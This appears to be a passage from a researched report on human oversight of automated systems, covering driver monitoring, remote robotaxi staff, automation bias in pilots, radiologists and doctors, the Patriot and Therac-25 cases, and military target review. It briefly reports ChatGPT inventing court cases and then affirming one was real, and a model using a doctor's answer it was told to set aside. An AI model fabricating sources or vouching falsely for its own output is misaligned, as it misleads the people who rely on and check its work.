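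| A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | Takes effect only after repeated inattention |
| Larger warnings, higher on the screen | Only in the Model 3 and Model Y |

By April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also questions why Tesla made related software changes outside the recall.

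The 20 crashes show that the new software did not prevent every crash, but it may still have reduced the number. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year before the recall, or roughly 18 a month, and counted fewer than five a month afterwards. However, the later count was preliminary, and some cars received the software later than others. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need the distance driven with each version, which it asked Tesla to supply.

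According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99% of the recalled cars had the new software by the end of 2025. That figure does not measure safety. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the recall by early December 2026.

Tesla has stopped including automatic steering in new cars in North America. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* connects the decision to a California ruling on misleading marketing, not to the recall, and AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) notes that existing owners keep the feature. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on federal records that list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, as engaged. The records are partly redacted, and the fact that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash.

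NHTSA is also investigating how Full Self-Driving behaves in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation, which is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to CBT News, the system in some of these crashes either did not detect that its view was degraded or did not alert the driver in time. An alert can help an inattentive driver only if the software detects the problem.

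### Supervising driverless cars from a distance

Robotaxi companies have moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to an office. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none would disclose how often those staff intervene.

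Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, which works out at about 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty. Agents can't watch the road for that many cars, so they only answer queries the cars send. According to The Verge, Waymo told a senator that these exchanges typically last only seconds.

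Only a special Waymo team in the United States can move a stopped car after a crash or other incident, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Hawkins (2026) reports that this team can prompt a car to move at only 2 mph, while Tesla's staff sometimes drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

The network delay between a car and its remote staff is less dangerous at low speeds. Waymo puts this delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), a car travels 2.3 metres in the shorter time and 3.8 metres in the longer. At 10 mph, it travels only about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds. An agent who needs five seconds to understand the scene adds much more delay than the network does, so remote staff can't be the main protection against a sudden hazard.

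A supervisor who waits for queries avoids the long, uneventful watch that Mackworth studied, but relies on the software to detect when it needs help. Cummings writes that Waymo had to recall its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. If the software classifies such a manoeuvre as safe, nothing triggers a query.

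Queries can also arrive all at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. If 1,000 cars stopped and each needed a minute of an agent's time, 70 agents would take about 14 minutes to help them all.

Cummings goes further and says that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them depend on remote staff. But an agent responsible for dozens of cars can't prevent most crashes by watching, so the software must avoid most of them by itself. How much the agents help will remain unclear until companies publish how often agents intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 cases in 2020 of its software being switched off during a drive, but the two figures may count different things.

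### Skills that fade

A supervisor who pays attention may still lack the skill to take over. Bainbridge expected that, without use, physical skills would deteriorate and knowledge would become harder to recall. She also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned how.

Doctors may already be getting worse at finding growths on their own after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI, though not generative AI, to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months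 after.

A drop of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the study compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. With samples of this size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study also cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort after getting used to the highlights. The result is concerning, but a randomised study is needed to confirm it.

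Pilots seem to lose some skills more easily than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they had seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, tasks that require thinking ahead. If military staff are similar, officers who mostly review target files drafted by a model could still know how to write a file but become worse at noticing when something is missing from one.

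### Which remedies help

Monitoring systems can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but drivers can also learn to get around them. In a study published in 2024, the IIHS, the insurers' research institute, gave 14 people a Tesla for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered almost 4,000 attention reminders. Between the first week and the last, the number of reminders that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by almost two thirds. The drivers also learned to satisfy the system quickly and return to what they had been doing.

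Drivers may not act even when they are watching the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object because they expected the car to deal with it, an expectation that a camera tracking their gaze could not detect.

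The evidence for alerts is better, at least when they come in time. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning. Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare faults, but warned that too many flashing lights confuse operators, and asked who would notice if the alarm itself failed. False alarms also cause problems, and were the reason Uber's engineers built a braking delay into the car involved in the fatal Tempe crash.

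Limiting where a system can run is promising but has not been tested in a good trial. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, the system could not have been running when the car in Virginia hit the turning truck, though the driver might still have been inattentive. Tesla's recall addressed use outside limited-access highways by increasing the warnings, according to Fortune (2024). A block should be more reliable than warnings because it doesn't depend on the driver's response, but it would also remove any benefit the system has on those roads.

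Practice can help people notice rare faults and keep their skills. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of training with many targets and immediate feedback. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then tell the screener it was a test. Bainbridge warned against making a real automatic controller fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A test image avoids most of that danger if the screener quickly learns it was artificial.

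Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A clinic could schedule some colonoscopies without AI, though the Polish study did not test whether this prevents the decline. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience from daily work.

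The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is a professional association for people who study such work. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), it urges Congress to ban AI from critical uses, including defence and transport, unless the AI shows people what it is doing and how well it is performing. Developers would also have to test, before deployment, whether the people monitoring the AI can detect its errors and respond to them.

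None of these remedies gives a person enough time if a failure develops within a few seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures. She thought engineers should not build the system if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

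## Why people approve wrong recommendations

A person who must approve each of a machine's outputs has an advantage over the supervisor of a self-driving car, because nothing happens until they decide. Yet people often approve a wrong recommendation even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence.

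Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a truck because software labelled it a tank, and an error of omission by never asking who else uses a warehouse, because the software gave no warning.

### Following false instructions and missing silent failures

In a 1999 paper, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues compared people doing the same job with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target, watching gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

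The aid gave no prompt at six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six events on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave a false instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 65% of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the computer does not explain their errors well. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

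Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right so often. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that looked only at the average might overlook the new errors.

Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the aircraft's alert system gave a false engine fire warning. The pilots knew of five other indicators they could check, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

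### Radiologists with a wrong second opinion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

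| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap in the table is probably there because correct suggestions improved the ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points out that the system was simulated. The study therefore measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

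A small study from July 2026 did use a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less closely when using AI.

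But in the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, readers gave the right answer more often with the software than without it. This may be because the software scores each mark, and a low score can reassure a reader who was already suspicious.

An officer who signs off on military targets sees only what the system has proposed. The officer can reject something the system has wrongly identified as a tank, but reviewing the proposals does not reveal an ambulance that the software left off the map.

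### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, and had a chance to change their answer. The suggestion supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, either extensively tested or still in testing.

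People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. This rate was about three percentage points higher when the task was harder because they had less time or more of the aircraft was hidden. They also changed their answer more often if the adviser was extensively tested.

When the suggestion came from an algorithm, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that those who know more have learned its limits.

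These percentages measure how much people relied on advice, which includes switching to the right answer. When people who had done badly in the practice rounds switched between a right and a wrong answer, the switch was an improvement about half the time if they knew little about AI, no better than chance, and nearly 70% of the time if they knew a lot. Members of the public answering a survey are only a rough substitute for trained operators, who know the aircraft better but also face the consequences of hesitating.

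### When following the machine is reasonable

Agreeing with a machine can be reasonable rather than a bias. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a vehicle is a tank in 98% of cases, and an officer working alone does so in 90%, with independent errors. Only the model is right in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases, and only the officer is right in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. These are the cases where they disagree, so the model is right in about 84% of their disagreements.

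An officer who always defers to the model when they disagree will be right more often than one who always overrules it, but will never correct its mistakes. Review helps only if the officer can tell which disagreements are among the 16% in which the model is wrong.

People seem to be better at rejecting wrong recommendations when they are good at the task themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Here g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results.

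Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

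Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, from only 171 comparisons). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The exact values may therefore contain errors, but the pattern matches the earlier one.

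If models keep improving, a human check could therefore lower average accuracy in more and more tasks. It could still be useful for weapons. In most of the 2024 experiments, the person could replace the machine's answer with their own, whereas an officer who can only block a proposed strike cannot add a wrong target. This officer can err only by approving a bad proposal or blocking a good one. Average accuracy also counts these two mistakes equally, although approving a bad strike may kill civilians.

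### Doctors and language models

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, but the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the recommendations shown to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

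Real errors are usually less frequent. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each, saw the model's answers and citations, and could then change their own answers. The review process helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

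Doctors were less likely to resist bad advice when a citation seemed to support it. In cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

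Doctors can also trust a model too little. In the same study, they rejected about 36% of the right answers that would have corrected their own mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone.

Human review worked best in a trial with pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists became less accurate in only 32 observations after seeing the AI's output, and in 12 of those, by a strict definition, the cause was adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists knew the task well, and the AI was usually right.

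### Time pressure and the Patriot shootdowns

On March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as FlightGlobal reports. A British inquiry into the first case found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they approved the launch.

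The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that friendly fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. That is consistent with 11 targets, of which two were friendly aircraft and nine were Iraqi missiles. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system worked largely automatically and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". The panel thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks.

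The crews' training did not fit this war, however. Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so an object on the radar was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. Even a low rate of wrong labels could therefore mean that a large share of the apparent targets were false.

Trust in software was only one cause. CNAS (2017), an American defence think tank, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. The equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very badly. SpaceNews reports that the panel recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's own investigators also wanted to re-examine how much expertise operators need. Making operators responsible for more decisions will not help much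 if they have only a minute and no better information than the computer.

### Volume and the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that overdosed patients, shows how frequent requests for approval can lead people to approve something wrong. After many kinds of fault, the machine paused and let the operator continue by pressing a single key. According to *The Operator Interface*, an account of its controls, operators could do this five times before the machine required a full reset. Some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64.

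According to lecture slides from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, operators could see up to 40 such faults a day. Investigating each one for ten minutes would have taken almost seven hours. The pauses had never seemed to harm anyone, so pressing the key was a sensible habit until a pause signalled something dangerous.

In one accident with a radiation therapy machine, the screen showed "Malfunction 54". *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* records that this code meant a dose was either too high or too low, and that the manuals did not explain it. The patient had received a massive overdose, but the display showed that he had received only 6 of the prescribed 202 units of radiation. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose.

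Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, applies the Therac-25 case to military AI in Military Times. He argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". That goes too far as a general rule, since the doctors in Chanda's study corrected many more mistakes than they introduced. But those doctors could read the question and the sources, while the Therac-25 operator had a meaningless code and a false reading. Even a careful person would have struggled to make the right choice with that information.

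### Fluent documents that nobody checked

Some reviewers approve false text even when they have time to check it and could do so easily. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and a colleague had signed the filing without looking up the cases. The first lawyer had tried to check one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes.

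In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. The false references got past both Deloitte's review and the government's, and a university researcher who knew the field found them after the government had published the report.

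Such cases show that reviewers sometimes skip even easy checks, and a polished document looks as though somebody has already checked it. They are not a basis for estimating how often reviews fail, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers and consultants remove before anyone else sees them.

Researchers have less evidence that fluent language itself makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. The effect of hard-to-check output is better supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently.

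People also approve wrong recommendations because they learned to trust the model on easy cases. An officer who has seen a model correctly identify 100 tanks in open desert may be less inclined to check its identifications of vehicles under trees in a town.

### What 1,000 approvals a day would involve

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they stop 12 and approve the other 8, which is 0.8% of all recommendations.

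Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender program. If an army received 1,000 recommendations a day, one person working at that rate could review them all in 5.6 hours. At five minutes each, the review would take 83 hours, or about ten and a half eight-hour shifts. If 20 of the recommendations were wrong and the extra time raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%, the army would approve six fewer wrong targets a day, with about 13 extra hours of review for each error caught.

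Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. The table shows two invented review teams, one of which is much more suspicious.

| Review | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Lenient: catches 60% of errors, rejects 5% of correct ones | 8 | 49 |
| Strict: catches 90% of errors, rejects 20% of correct ones | 2 | 196 |

The strict team prevents six more wrong approvals than the lenient team but rejects 147 more correct recommendations, about 25 for every wrong approval prevented. That is worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation is more than 25 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. It may well be for a planned attack on a building, since the army can gather more information and decide again the next day, but a wrong rejection can also kill when the recommendation concerns ambulances or incoming missiles.

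Even the lenient team is wrong in 49 of its 61 rejections. A commander who reviews the rejections will therefore see mostly unnecessary delays, while the wrong approvals may never come to light. This gives the commander a reason to press the reviewers to approve more, even if they are doing what the army needs.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. Requiring human oversight then gives officials a false sense of security. Officials can adopt a faulty or controversial system because a person will check it, and when it causes harm, they and the company that sold it can blame that person.

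Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system. For a targeting model, this would mean testing officers together with the model before anyone relied on their signatures.

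Defenders of human review can reply that it does catch errors. On average, people with AI outperform people alone, and a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors is much better than no reviewer. An army that already wanted the model might keep using it without a reviewer and let all 20 errors take effect. A named person can also refuse a strike for reasons other than accuracy, for example because it would be lawful but unwise.

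These replies are arguments against abolishing human review, which Green does not propose. They don't justify treating a signature as evidence of safety when nobody has measured which errors the reviewers catch. The weaker part of Green's argument is the claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems. A survey of policies can show the assumptions behind the rules, but not whether officials would have rejected the systems without the rules.

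The EU's AI Act and American policy on autonomous weapons partly address the criticism by requiring effective oversight and realistic testing. But neither covers military software that only recommends targets, where a reviewer's signature may be the main safeguard.

### Judging first, and checking against something else

There is only weak evidence that reviewers approve fewer wrong recommendations when they record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Without the model, doctors scored 75%.

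But the model in that trial was usually right, so the doctors had little to gain from resisting it. Judging first should help mainly when the advice is wrong, and the trial was not designed to test that. The doctors in Chanda's study always answered first, yet many abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model. Recording the first judgment would still let an army identify disagreements and send them to someone else.

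The officer and the model must each reach a judgment without seeing the other's. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it apparently used that answer anyway. A model that repeats an officer's mistake will seem to confirm it. The safest arrangement is to withhold the officer's judgment from the model until it has finished its analysis.

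Reviewers also need data that do not come from the model, but having them is not enough. The students in Skitka's experiment had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the false instructions. A sign-off form could therefore require the officer to enter something that only the original source contains, such as the date of the latest satellite image. An officer at Central Command who had to do this might have noticed that the data on the Minab school were out of date.

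### Warnings, training and explanations

General instructions to be careful do little. In a second experiment, Skitka's team told some students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and showed half the students the word "Verify" with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining automation bias worked better. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no instruction.

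Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that training is a popular response to apparent over-reliance but does not address all of its causes. The trial in Pakistan supports this argument, since the doctors had just completed a course on AI and still did worse when given flawed advice.

A warning about a particular case may be more useful than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others,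 with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is encouraging, but other models may spot errors that researchers inserted more easily than errors that models make naturally. If all the models learned from the same outdated map, they could all approve a false target.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people use AI advice well. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, people improved more with AI that explained its answers, but the experiments also differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation helps reviewers who can check its claims, but it may only make the advice more convincing to those who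 cannot.

### A second reviewer and a limit on cases

A common remedy is to add a second reviewer, but this catches more errors only if the two reviewers don't always miss the same ones. If each misses 40% of errors independently, and either can refuse a recommendation, together they miss 16%, or about 3 of the 20 daily errors. They also reject about 96 correct recommendations, compared with 49 for one reviewer. If both miss the same errors, 8 still get through.

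Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors. The two students in each pair were hardly independent, because they shared a screen and the second also had arithmetic problems to solve. People may also make less effort when they think someone else is checking. Perhaps this happened with the lawyer who signed a colleague's unchecked research.

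Review works better when people and models judge each case separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combining the diagnoses of people and AI models gave better results than using either alone, because people and models made different errors. An army could copy this by having the second reviewer work from the original reports, without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

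None of these experiments tested a limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle. The case for a limit is mostly arithmetic, since a reviewer who spends five minutes on each recommendation can get through only 96 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. The limit has to bind the commander as well as the reviewer, because the reviewer can't control how fast a headquarters works. Recommendations beyond the limit must wait or lapse rather than take effect automatically. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise treats organisations as one of three sources of automation bias, along with users and technical design.

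### Planted errors and the freedom to refuse

An army could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If the army in the example added 20 a day to the 1,000 recommendations, it would have 100 results after five days. If reviewers caught 60 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice them.

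The planted cases must resemble the model's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. They are also dangerous, because a false target could reach a weapon if a reviewer approves it. The software would have to remove planted cases after the reviewer decides, and someone would have to verify that it always does.

Threatening reviewers with blame seems less effective than one might expect. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

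Researchers have not yet shown that protecting reviewers from punishment for refusing makes them catch more errors. The reason to protect them is that four in five of the lenient team's refusals are mistaken. If each mistaken refusal counts against reviewers, they can best protect their careers by approving nearly everything. An army could instead assess reviewers on the planted cases, including some correct ones, where it knows the right answer and can count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.
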